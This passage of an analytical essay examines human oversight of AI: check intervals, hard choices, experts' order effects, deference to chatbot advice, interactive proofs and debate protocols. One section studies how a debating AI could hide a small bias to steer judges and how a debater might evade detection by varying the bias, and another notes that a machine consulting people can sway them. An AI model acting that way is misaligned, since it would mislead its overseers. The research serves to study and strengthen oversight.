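Their argument applies only if two such runs are really possible. Li and colleagues say that this must be shown for each system, and that it does not follow merely from people having set the goal. If the agent could see the directory, for example, the two records would differ and the problem would disappear.

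Li and colleagues also use the halting problem to prove that no program can determine, for every system, whether it will keep its goal forever. A source that could do this would have to be non-computable. They add that "its physical or human realization requires a separate argument", which they do not offer.

### How often to check

Since nobody can certify every system in advance, Li and colleagues recommend checking during operation, and they give a formula for how far apart the checks can be. They divide the work into units. For a coding agent, one unit might be a cycle of editing, testing and retrying. Suppose that each unit is correct with a probability of at least p, provided all the earlier ones were. Then L units in a row are all correct with a probability of at least p^L. If the designer wants this probability to be at least τ, the largest permissible number of units between checks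 is

L* = ⌊ln τ / ln p⌋,

where the brackets mean rounding down to a whole number.

For example, suppose p is 0.95 and τ is 0.5. Then ln τ is about −0.693 and ln p about −0.0513, so the quotient is 13.5 and L* is 13. The probability that thirteen units in a row are all correct is at least 0.513, but for fourteen the guaranteed minimum falls to 0.488. If p rises to 0.99, L* rises to 68. If p stays at 0.95 but the designer wants τ to be 0.9, L* is only 2.

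With τ at 0.5, nearly half of the stretches between checks may contain an error, so reliability depends heavily on the checker. Li and colleagues assume that the checker never spoils correct work and corrects faulty work with probability at least q. A task of 100 units needs eight checks. If q is 0.99, the probability that at least one check leaves an error in place is at most 3.8 per cent. If q is 0.8, that limit rises to 56 per cent.

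For a single check at the end of the task, the formula gives a limit of 1 per cent if q is 0.99. This does not show that one check is better than eight, because the figure of 3.8 per cent includes errors that a later check would repair, and the 1 per cent assumes that a checker can correct 100 units of work as reliably as 13. Also, only early checks help if an action is irreversible, such as deleting a database.

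The checker in the formula need not be human. A set of automated tests with a high q would do better than an inattentive engineer. Li and colleagues cite a meta-analysis of 106 experiments in which people working with AI did better than people alone, but on average worse than whichever was better alone, the people or the AI. People who check AI output also sometimes turn correct answers into wrong ones, and the formula omits these errors. Designers therefore have to measure how well their checkers perform in practice.

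### Hard choices

The philosopher Ruth Chang wants AI systems to turn to people for a different reason. In *Human in the Loop!*, she calls a choice hard if its options are comparable, but neither is better and they are not equally good. She describes such options as "on a par". Examples include choosing between careers in medicine and architecture, or between living in the city and in the country.

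The usual argument for parity starts with a woman who thinks that neither a career in law nor one in graphic design would be better for her. If the two were exactly equal, a slightly higher salary in law would make law the better choice. But a small rise in salary would not normally settle the matter, so the two are not equal. In Cherwell's interview *Ruth Chang* (2026), Chang says that ethics, law and economics all wrongly assume that "better", "worse" and "equal" are the only possibilities.

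A sceptic may say that the woman doesn't know which career is better, or that "better" is vague. Chang replies that, as far as the options themselves are concerned, tossing a coin is permissible in cases of uncertainty or vagueness but never in a hard choice. This reply is not decisive, because most people would think it rash to choose a career by tossing a coin even if their only problem was uncertainty.

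Whether or not parity exists, a program can recognise many of the choices Chang has in mind. Suppose it scores law at 8 for security and 4 for creativity, and design at 4 for security and 8 for creativity. It compares the totals as the weight on security varies from 40 to 60 per cent, with the rest on creativity. At 40 per cent, design wins by 6.4 to 5.6, and at 60 per cent, law wins by the same margin. The program therefore reports a hard choice and asks the woman. If law's score for security rises to 8.5, design still wins at 40 per cent, so the small improvement does not settle the choice.

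Chang may object that this captures indeterminate weights, which she distinguishes from parity. But the program would still ask for human input in cases like hers. Wang (2025), in *AI Agents and Hard Choices*, argues that agents based on multi-objective optimisation, a standard method for pursuing several aims at once, cannot identify such cases. This seems to be a limit of that method rather than of programs in general. The McCusker Institute's lecture notice *Artificial intelligence and value alignment* reports that work is under way on systems that recognise hard choices, including some based on language models.

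Chang thinks machines can never take over the step that comes after a system has recognised a hard choice. Cheng's *Write-up of Ethics in AI Colloquium* summarises a talk Chang gave in Oxford in February 2025, in which she said that people respond to hard choices by either committing or drifting. If a woman choosing between Tom, Dick and Harry as partners commits to Harry, she puts herself behind a life with him, which makes him the best partner for her. If she drifts into a relationship with him, she still chooses him, but he remains on a par with Tom and Dick. Her response shapes what she has reason to value afterwards. A machine might predict that she would commit to Harry, but if it acts on that prediction and she never commits, its values no longer match hers.

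Chang's argument does not imply that commitment is non-computable, since she allows that a machine might predict it. She argues that predicting an act is not the same as performing it. Similarly, even a perfectly accurate prediction that two people will marry does not make them married.

Wang objects that a human in the loop is not enough in many settings where AI agents have to decide. A system that dispatches ambulances, for example, cannot wait for a committee to meet. People can commit in advance to how the system should weigh response times against fairness between districts. But they will not foresee every hard choice, and the system will have to settle the rest in some other way.

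### What people can supply without exceeding computation

A hospital's AI system may have no record that a patient would rather keep her voice than live a year longer. If she tells it, a program can use that information like any other data. The hospital also needs her consent before operating. Consent is an exercise of authority, so a prediction of what she would say cannot replace it.

A hospital needs to ask a patient what she wants and to get her consent, whether or not her mind is computable. Suppose neuroscientists proved that some Turing machine would say everything she will ever say. The hospital would still have to ask her, because it does not have that machine, and even if it did, it would still need her consent. If her brain instead did something no program can do, that would not entitle her to decide for another patient.

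Given this distinction, human oversight supports the argument for non-computable components much less than it seems to. The coding agent needs information about which service its alias refers to, and Chang's hard choices need someone to make an actual commitment. Neither case requires a person to compute a function that no Turing machine can compute. To use people as a non-computable component, one still needs some other reason to think that they are one, such as a successful version of Lucas's or Penrose's argument.

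Li and colleagues conclude that human judgement is "ineliminable" from AI systems that serve human purposes. They hold that the right to set or revise a system's goal must remain with people or institutions, even if machines do all the routine checking, and they call whoever has this right the system's principal. Their conclusion is close to true by definition, given how they define these systems, and it applies in the same sense to a thermostat, because somebody has to decide how warm the room should be.

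The conclusion still matters in practice because institutions are responsible for the statements machines make on their behalf. Air Canada's chatbot told a passenger that he could claim a discounted fare after his trip, which the airline did not allow. Air Canada argued that the chatbot was responsible for its own statements, but a Canadian tribunal rejected that argument.

However, this kind of authority depends on law and morality, and no theorem determines either. A legislature could give a machine the right to revise its own goals. Many people would think this a terrible idea, but it would not contradict anything Li and colleagues prove. They acknowledge that society has to judge whether the principal's standard is legitimate.

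A defender of non-computable judgement might reply that people have authority only because they can recognise reasons, and that no program can do this. Authority does require some understanding, which is why an unconscious patient cannot consent. But it does not depend closely on how well a person judges. A competent patient may refuse an operation even if her surgeon is a much better judge of whether she needs it. Nobody has shown that a program could not have the ordinary understanding the law requires of her.

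### Whether experts judge consistently

People who exercise authority do not have to be right, but people whom a system consults for their judgement should at least be reliable. Expertise in moral philosophy may not make them so. Schwitzgebel and Cushman (2012), in *Expertise in Moral Reasoning?*, found that the order in which philosophers read moral dilemmas affected their judgements roughly as much as other people's.

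*Philosophers' Biased Judgments Persist Despite Training, Expertise and Reflection*, a second study by Schwitzgebel and Cushman, was designed to make any effect of expertise easier to detect. They recruited 497 people with graduate degrees in philosophy, nearly all of them PhDs, and 921 with graduate degrees in other subjects. Participants rated pairs of trolley problems from 1 (extremely morally good) to 7 (extremely morally bad). In one case, someone saves five people from a runaway boxcar by switching it to a track where it kills one. In the other, someone saves the five by pushing a hiker in front of the boxcar.

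Of all participants, 24 per cent rated the two actions the same when the switch came first, and 45 per cent did when the push came first. In another version, someone pulls a lever that drops the victim onto the track through a trapdoor. The share who rated this the same as the switch was 46 per cent when the switch came first and 70 per cent when the trapdoor came first. The order effect was not detectably smaller among the philosophers.

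The wording of a question had an even larger effect. Some participants read about a disease that would kill 800 people, and chose between saving 200 for certain and a gamble with a one in four chance of saving everyone. Others read about the same kind of choice, described by how many would die. Among philosophers, 32 per cent preferred the gamble when the question described lives saved, and 79 per cent when it described deaths. Among the other academics, the figures were 43 and 83 per cent.

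Schwitzgebel and Cushman told half of the participants to reflect carefully and consider other ways of describing each case, and made them wait 15 seconds before answering. These participants took about twice as long over the trolley problems, but order influenced them just as much. Philosophers who claimed expertise on those issues were no less influenced by it. Among professors who specialised in ethics, 26 per cent rated the two trolley cases equally when the switch case came first, and 56 per cent did when it came second. For the other philosophers, the shares were 42 and 52 per cent, though this difference between the groups could be due to chance.

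Philosophers' general principles may be steadier than their verdicts on particular cases. The 2012 study found that the order of the dilemmas also affected whether philosophers accepted the doctrine of double effect, which holds that harming someone as a means of saving others is worse than harming them as a side effect. The later study found no such effect, as 59 per cent accepted the doctrine in one order and 62 per cent in the other.

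Some of these shifts might be reasonable. The psychologist David Mandel suggests that people may read "200 will be saved" as "at least 200", which would make the safe option better than it looks. Schwitzgebel and Cushman reply that the same wording should then have had the same effect in the second scenario each person read, but it did not. A fairer defence of the philosophers is that trolley problems are designed to be difficult. The study gives no reason to think that what people have just read would change their opinion of torturing children for fun.

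The argument for non-computable components requires a source that is right in every case of an unbounded class, and the results still count against treating experts as that source. If philosophers say that two actions are equally bad when the questions come in one order, but not when they come in the other, at least one of the answers is wrong, provided the question has a right answer. Language models show similar faults. Cheung and her colleagues found that rewording a question reversed a model's advice.

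Order effects are a particular problem when a machine consults a person repeatedly, because the machine chooses the questions, their order and their wording. The person has many opportunities to influence the result, but so does the machine to influence the person. Order effects could also occur in court. *Case Order Effects in Legal Decision-Making* describes them as widespread in moral judgement, but notes that researchers have seldom looked for them in legal decisions. It suggests that people may have assumed legal decisions are free of order effects because such effects would be so incompatible with the values of a legal system.

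### Whether people defer to the machine

Consulting a person also adds little if the person simply repeats the machine's recommendation. Krügel, Ostermaier and Uhl (2025), in *ChatGPT’s advice drives moral judgments with or without justification*, tested whether people follow a chatbot's moral advice because of its arguments. The published version, *Justification optional*, reports on 1,269 participants, who each received advice about a moral dilemma. The researchers varied whether the advice came with a justification and whether participants believed it came from ChatGPT or a human adviser.

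Participants accepted advice without reasons as readily as advice with reasons, whichever source they believed it came from. Krügel and colleagues suggest that advice lets people escape a dilemma with little effort. On this account, chatbots worsen an existing problem because their advice is so easy to get.

The participants responded to a hypothetical case and had no professional duty to get it right, so a judge or doctor might be more careful. But if overseers behave as the participants did, requiring an AI system to explain its recommendations will not by itself make overseers check them.

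The European Union's data protection law restricts fully automated decisions that significantly affect people, such as the refusal of a loan. A company might try to satisfy it by having a person approve the result. Chiodo and colleagues discuss a case about the German credit-scoring company SCHUFA, in which a person made the final decision but the court still treated the decision as automated. Chiodo and colleagues think that questions at earlier stages could have stopped people from relying on the score automatically.

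Some simpler precautions also reduce bias, although they take time and do not guarantee that overseers' verdicts are right. An overseer can record a verdict before seeing the machine's recommendation, so that any later change is visible. Several overseers can consider the same cases in different orders, and a system can present each choice in terms of both lives saved and deaths.

Framing effects matter more for some purposes than for others. A patient might refuse an operation because her surgeon mentioned the 10 per cent of patients who die rather than the 90 per cent who survive. Her refusal still binds the surgeon, but it is poor evidence that the operation would have been a mistake.

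## Checking answers from a source more powerful than the checker

People often adopt a machine's advice without checking it, and if the machine reasons better than they do, they cannot check it by redoing its work. Since the 1980s, computer scientists have developed ways for a weak checker to question a much stronger source and probably catch false answers. The checker does not have to trust the source or understand how it works. But when the question is about values, these methods still depend on people answering some small questions correctly.

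### Questions with a secret coin toss

A graph is a set of dots with lines between some of them. Two graphs are isomorphic if relabelling the dots of one turns it into the other. Suppose graph A has four dots and the lines 1–2, 2–3 and 3–4, which form a chain. Graph B has the lines 1–2, 1–3 and 1–4, which form a star. No relabelling turns a chain into a star. With thousands of dots, this can be much harder to see. A relabelling that works proves that two graphs are isomorphic, but there is no equally simple proof that none works.

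Ji, Natarajan and colleagues (2020), in *MIP*=RE*, describe how a powerful source can convince a checker that two graphs are not isomorphic:

1. The checker secretly tosses a coin to choose one of the two graphs.
2. It relabels the dots at random and sends the result to the source.
3. The source says which graph the checker started from.
4. The checker accepts the answer if it matches the coin.

If the checker sends the lines 4–1, 4–2 and 4–3, the source sees a star and answers "B". But if A and B had both been chains, the shuffled chain could equally well have come from either, and the source could only guess. A lying source therefore passes one round with probability 1/2 and k rounds with probability (1/2)^k, which is less than one in a million for 20 rounds. More computing power, even an oracle for the halting problem, would not help it, because the shuffled graph carries no information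 about the coin.

This is an interactive proof. In the late 1980s, Manuel Blum and Sampath Kannan applied the same idea to checking programs. Suppose a program reports that A and B are not isomorphic. The checker flips a coin to pick one of them, shuffles it as before, and asks the program whether the result is isomorphic to A. A correct program answers yes only when the coin picked A. If the program instead reports that A and B are isomorphic, the checker uses its answers about marked versions of the graphs to build a relabelling, dot by dot, and then tests that relabelling directly. A program that is right about all graphs always passes, and one that is wrong about A and B almost certainly fails. Rice's theorem doesn't rule out this kind of check, because the checker examines one answer rather than everything the program might do.

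Interactive proofs with one source can settle exactly the problems in the class PSPACE. These are the problems a program can solve using memory that grows no faster than a fixed power of the question's length, however much time it takes. They are all decidable, so a checker needs more than this kind of proof for the halting problem.

### Two entangled sources and the halting problem

A checker can verify more by questioning two sources that cannot communicate than by questioning one, just as a detective can learn more from two suspects in separate rooms, because their stories have to match. However, the sources may share quantum entanglement, a link between physical systems that makes the results of separate measurements agree in ways that no advance planning could achieve. Entanglement does not let the sources send messages to each other, but it might help them coordinate false answers.

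Ji and colleagues proved that quantum entanglement between the sources also greatly increases what honest sources can prove. For any program M, one can quickly construct a game in which the checker sends one question to each source and accepts or rejects their pair of answers. If M halts, the sources have a strategy that always wins. If M runs forever, no strategy wins more than half the time. Twenty wins in a row would therefore convince the checker that M halts, because the sources would have less than a one in a million chance of winning them all if M ran forever.

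Running M would also confirm that it halts, but that might take 10^100 steps. In the game, the checker's work depends on the length of M's text, not on how long M runs. Ji and colleagues start with a series of games in which the checker runs M for n steps in game n. They then compress the series by having the sources do most of the checker's work, including choosing its questions, while the checker tests that they did it properly. Game n of the compressed series covers 2^n steps. Finally, they define a series that is its own compressed version, so its games cover any number of steps without repeated compression.

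The sources do not need any non-computable ability to win. If M halts, they can find this out by running it, although they may need an enormous amount of time and entanglement.

No game of this kind can convince the checker that a program never halts, for much the same reason that some safe software has no proof of safety. Suppose every program had a second game, which the sources could win more than half the time exactly when the program ran forever. A computer could run the program while searching through larger and larger quantum strategies for the second game. Either the program would halt or the search would succeed, so the computer would solve the halting problem, which is impossible.

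If the engineer's software is malicious, two entangled sources could therefore quickly prove this to the robot guard, but they could not always prove that safe software is safe. The customer who bought a box that supposedly solves the halting problem is in the same position, because she could not check a "no" answer from it.

*MIPco=coRE* (Lin, 2025) proved the reverse for a different mathematical model of entanglement. Ji and colleagues give each source its own quantum system. In Lin's model, both sources measure one shared system, and the order of their measurements must not affect the results. Two such sources can convince a checker that a program never halts, but not that it halts. Searching through strategies no longer works, because the search can miss the winning ones. A known algorithm instead calculates tighter and tighter upper limits on the chance of winning, so it eventually identifies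 any game that the sources cannot win.

Nobody can use the theorem to check the box's "no". The two models agree about all finite quantum systems, so the sources would in general need infinite systems. An experiment could in principle show which model fits nature, but Lin notes that the known game for testing this has about 10^20 possible questions and answers.

### Human judgement as a black box

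Interactive proofs rely on exact rules for the computation being checked, and no such rules exist for judging whether a contract clause is fair. Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2023), in *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*, therefore treat human judgement as an oracle that a long computation can consult. They point out that the main theorems about interactive proofs are false for computations that consult an arbitrary oracle.

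*How to Avoid Debate* (Chen, Kalai and Xi, 2026) explains why with a result by Barbara, Chiesa and Guan. The result of some computations changes if a single answer changes. For example, to confirm whether an odd number of people out of 1,000 said yes, a checker has to verify all 1,000 answers. A second source can solve this problem by pointing out where the first one lied.

In *AI safety via debate*, Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) proposed training two AI systems to argue in front of a human judge. Each system gives an answer, they take turns making short statements, and the judge decides which one gave the most true and useful information. The method depends on the claim that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie".

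Suppose Alice says that there are seven primes from 1 to 16. There are six, but the judge does not want to count them. Alice has to split her total between the two halves of the range, so she claims four primes from 1 to 8 and three from 9 to 16. Bob disputes the three. Alice then claims one prime from 9 to 12 and two from 13 to 16, and Bob disputes the two. After two more rounds, Alice is left claiming that 15 is prime, and the judge only has to notice that it is 3 × 5. If Alice had told the truth at the start, Bob would have had no false number to dispute.

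Irving and colleagues show that, with perfect play, debate can settle every problem in PSPACE in front of a judge who can do only quick calculations. A single source questioned interactively can settle the same problems, but debate still works when the computation consults an oracle. If two debaters disagree about how many primes there are up to 2^1000, they can narrow the dispute to a single number by halving the range 1,000 times. Perfect play is a demanding assumption, however, because the best method they cite for counting those primes takes about 2^500 steps, which no real debater could carry out.

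### A long argument and a few human answers

Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras wanted a debate that honest AI systems could carry out. One debater writes out the whole computation, including every human answer it relies on. The other points to one step it thinks is wrong, and the judge checks only that step. If a contract has 10,000 clauses, a person might have to read only the disputed one. An honest debater needs to do little more work than the task itself requires, even against an opponent with unlimited computing power.

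People do not always agree, so the first debater can predict what share will say yes. In one example, the first debater is an AI system reviewing research on whether caffeine helps students learn. It leaves out a study because of a clear flaw and predicts that three quarters of people would see the flaw. If its opponent objects, the judge puts the question to human raters, and the first debater wins if the share who agree is close enough to three quarters.

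Small errors in such predictions can add up, so the protocol requires a limit, K, on how sensitive the result is to changes in the probabilities of human answers. If each probability changes by at most some small amount, the probability of the final result must change by less than K times that amount. The number of human answers the judge needs depends on K but not on the length of the computation.

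That number can still be huge. With the constants in the published protocol, settling one dispute takes about 20 million human answers when K is 1 and about 200 billion when K is 100. Brown-Cohen and colleagues chose these constants to make a proof work, not to reduce human effort, so a real implementation could need far fewer answers. But the theorem alone does not show that the method is practical.

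*Debate is efficient with your time*, a later paper by Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026), proves that the judge needs to read at most log s + 3 bits of a debate if a circuit with s logic gates can compute the answer. For a million gates, that is about 23 bits.

### Flaws that neither side can find

Bob can refute Alice's count of the primes only if he knows which half of the range contains the error. Sometimes he can know that an argument is wrong without being able to find the mistake. Suppose Alice claims that a 600-digit number is prime, when it is the product of two large primes. Bob can run a fast test that shows she is wrong, but no fast method is known for finding the factors on an ordinary computer. Alice divides the possible factors into ten ranges and claims that each one contains no factor. Bob has to guess which claim is false. Alice then divides the range he picked into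 ten smaller ones, and they repeat this for hundreds of rounds. Bob has almost no chance of picking a range that contains a factor every time.

Alice does not know where the factors are either. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) uses this fact to design a better debate. Alice still divides her claim into smaller ones, but Bob only has to say how probable each one is. Alice then picks one and says whether his probability is too high or too low. They repeat this with the claim she picked until they reach one that a person can judge.

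Suppose exactly one of Alice's ten claims is false and neither debater can tell which. Bob gives each a probability of 90 per cent. Alice then picks one and says that 90 per cent is too low. She gains 0.1 points if the claim is true and loses 0.9 if it is false. Her chance of picking a true claim is nine in ten, so her average gain is zero, and she gets no advantage from a flaw she cannot find.

Bob's probabilities must be good enough that Alice cannot spot a pattern in his errors. The proof shows that he can do this with limited extra work, which includes a factor of 2^(3q) if Alice makes q claims at a time. This factor is 64 for two claims and over a billion for ten, so she should make only a few at once.

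An honest Alice can also lose if her argument is too delicate. Brown-Cohen and colleagues call an argument stable if small errors about its parts cause only small errors about its conclusion. Suppose two thirds of studies find that a drug works, and Alice concludes that most studies do. Her conclusion is wrong only if at least a quarter of the favourable studies are flawed, so if each has a 1 per cent chance of being flawed, the chance that she is wrong is at most 4 per cent. But if an argument has 100 steps that all have to be right, and each has a 1 per cent chance of being wrong, the conclusion could be certain to be wrong, because exactly one step might always fail.

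The protocol rejects unstable arguments even when they are correct. Computers can check long mathematical proofs in other ways, but unstable moral arguments are harder to check. For example, an argument in population ethics moves in small steps from superb lives to lives barely worth living, and its conclusion depends on every step. Many people distrust that conclusion for much the same reason Bob would.

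A July 2026 revision corrected the theorem, which is about averages. It shows that training can reward Alice for answering correctly on nearly all the questions in some collection, if she can find stable arguments. That would be valuable for an AI judge, but it would not guarantee that every verdict is correct.

### Honest debaters with a second aim

Even a debater who wins with accurate statements can choose which ones to make. *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (Holland, Zhu and Xue, 2026) studies what a debater could do with this freedom. In the paper's example, a debater wants to win by arguing that a bridge is unsafe, but also wants to suggest that the owners neglected its maintenance, which is not under debate. It can do both by choosing evidence of danger that also points to neglect.

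In their model, a debater aims both to win and to convey information about a hidden fact, Q, which is either +1 or −1. They measure the information conveyed by how many bits of uncertainty about Q the debate removes for someone who already knows the question.

They apply the model to the debate with predicted human answers. At each step, an honest debater estimates the probability of the next result from repeated samples and reports the estimate. A biased debater adds a small amount, Δ, to its estimate if Q is +1 and subtracts Δ if Q is −1. The opponent makes its own estimate and objects if the two differ by too much.

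Holland and colleagues prove that a small enough bias hardly affects who wins. If the original computation would say yes 90 per cent of the time, the biased debater wins between 88.7 and 91.4 per cent of debates. For K = 1, these bounds hold for any Δ below 1/2,400, or about 0.04 percentage points, provided both debaters take enough samples.

No single step reveals the bias, but its effect accumulates. Over T steps, the information about Q grows at least in proportion to Δ²T, until the debate has revealed a fixed share of what there is to know about Q. For the same reason, detecting a bias of Δ in a coin takes roughly 1/Δ² tosses. A bias of 1/2,400 would therefore take about six million steps to detect. The result assumes that Q is uncertain to begin with and that every step has a probability between 1 and 99 per cent, since a nearly certain step leaves little room for bias.

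A debater can also convey information without misreporting any probability. Suppose a program searches a list for any item of a certain kind. Three quarters of these items are in the first half of the list if Q has one value, and in the second half if Q has the other. Every item the program finds is a correct answer, but its position is a strong clue to Q.

To limit the bias, Holland and colleagues let the opponent object to the average error over the last W steps as well as to single errors. An honest debater with a true claim still wins at least 60 per cent of the time, while one with a constant bias of at least 1/(d√W) wins less than 1 per cent of the time, where d is 150 if K is 1. With W = 10,000, that threshold is 1/15,000. A smaller bias can still go undetected, but it would need a debate of about 225 million steps to have the same effect. Checking the average over W steps takes the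 judge more work than checking a single step. The proof covers only a bias that always points the same way, so a debater might avoid detection by switching direction in a prearranged pattern that makes the errors cancel out.

The theorem concerns what an observer could work out from the record, but a human judge would never notice a bias of 0.04 percentage points. In moral debates, a debater's freedom to choose among true statements is probably more worrying than tiny numerical errors. Philosophers' verdicts on trolley problems depend on the order in which they read the problems, so a debater could influence a judge by choosing which honest comparison to make first.

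### Experiments with judges

Irving and colleagues ran a simple test with an image classifier as the judge. Two players argued about which digit a picture showed and revealed six of its pixels between them. The classifier was right 59.4 per cent of the time when it saw six random pixels and 88.9 per cent of the time after a debate.

Akbir Khan and colleagues tested debates in ordinary language in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024). Two language models defended different answers to a question about a story. They could read and quote the story, but the judge could not read it. Human judges chose the right answer 88 per cent of the time after a debate and 60 per cent without one. Judges that were weaker language models chose it 76 per cent of the time after a debate and 48 per cent without one.

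Julian Michael and colleagues (2023) tested whether debate helps a judge simply by providing relevant information. They compared debates between people with consultations, in which a single person advised the judge and defended the wrong answer half the time. Judges were right after 84 per cent of the debates and 74 per cent of the consultations, so having an opponent helped.

Today's models are much more capable than the ones in these experiments, and may be better at both misleading a judge and exposing lies. The answers to the questions were also in a text, and Khan's debaters could support their claims with quotations that the judge knew were genuine. Someone arguing about whether a prison sentence is just has no such text to quote.

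### When the small answers are wrong

Debate can extend people's judgement from small questions to large ones, but it does not provide an independent standard of good judgement. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (2026), like much of this research, models human judgement as a function that gives a fixed yes or no to each question. A debate succeeds if its conclusion follows from those answers, whether or not the answers are right.

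Suppose two AI systems debate what sentence a thief should get. They break the question down until they disagree only about how much a previous conviction should count, and then ask a person. If people give previous convictions too much weight, the system that correctly argues for less will lose, and the mistake will affect every sentence that depends on that judgement.

The damage from such errors depends on how the argument combines the answers. Suppose a verdict rests on 21 small judgements, each with an independent 10 per cent chance of being wrong. If all 21 must be right, the chance that at least one is wrong is 89 per cent. If only a majority must be right, the chance that most are wrong is less than one in 500,000.

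Chen and colleagues show that a checker does not need a second debater when a conclusion can survive a few wrong answers. Suppose the conclusion would stay the same if up to 1 per cent of the human answers changed. The source commits to a full list of questions and answers, using a cryptographic code that prevents it from changing the list later. It then proves that the conclusion follows from the list, and the checker asks people a random sample of the questions. If more than 1 per cent of the listed answers are false, 500 such checks have a less than 1 per cent chance of missing them all, however long the list is.

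This method also tolerates some human error. The conclusion will still be right if people's mistakes and the source's undetected lies together stay below 1 per cent. Chen and colleagues suggest making arguments more robust by rephrasing questions or by asking several people and taking the majority answer.

These precautions work against scattered mistakes but not against a shared prejudice. In 1850, a panel of slaveholders could have answered thousands of questions about how to treat enslaved people almost unanimously, and random checks would have confirmed that the source had reported their answers accurately. In 2023, Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras left open whether debate could work if the oracle was wrong about some of the questions. The work on prover–estimator debate still leaves systematic human error to future research.

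Irving and colleagues worried that judges might believe whatever they wanted to hear, and suggested choosing better judges, training them, and finding out which questions people cannot judge reliably. In a free debate, unlike in the formal versions, a debater can try to change the judge's mind about a small question. People have often overcome moral prejudices this way, but a skilled debater can also create new ones.

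Some moral questions may not divide into smaller ones. Dancy, for instance, holds that one can't tell whether someone's pleasure makes an action better without knowing more about the situation. If each smaller question has to include the whole case, the judge saves little work by answering only one of them.

Irving and colleagues accept that someone could trust debate to tell cats from dogs and still doubt that it works for complex moral questions. They propose testing whether longer debates reduce bias in fields where people's unaided answers are often biased. In ethics, researchers could do part of this without knowing the right answers, by having judges hear debates about two trolley problems in different orders and checking whether the order affects their verdicts less than it does without a debate.
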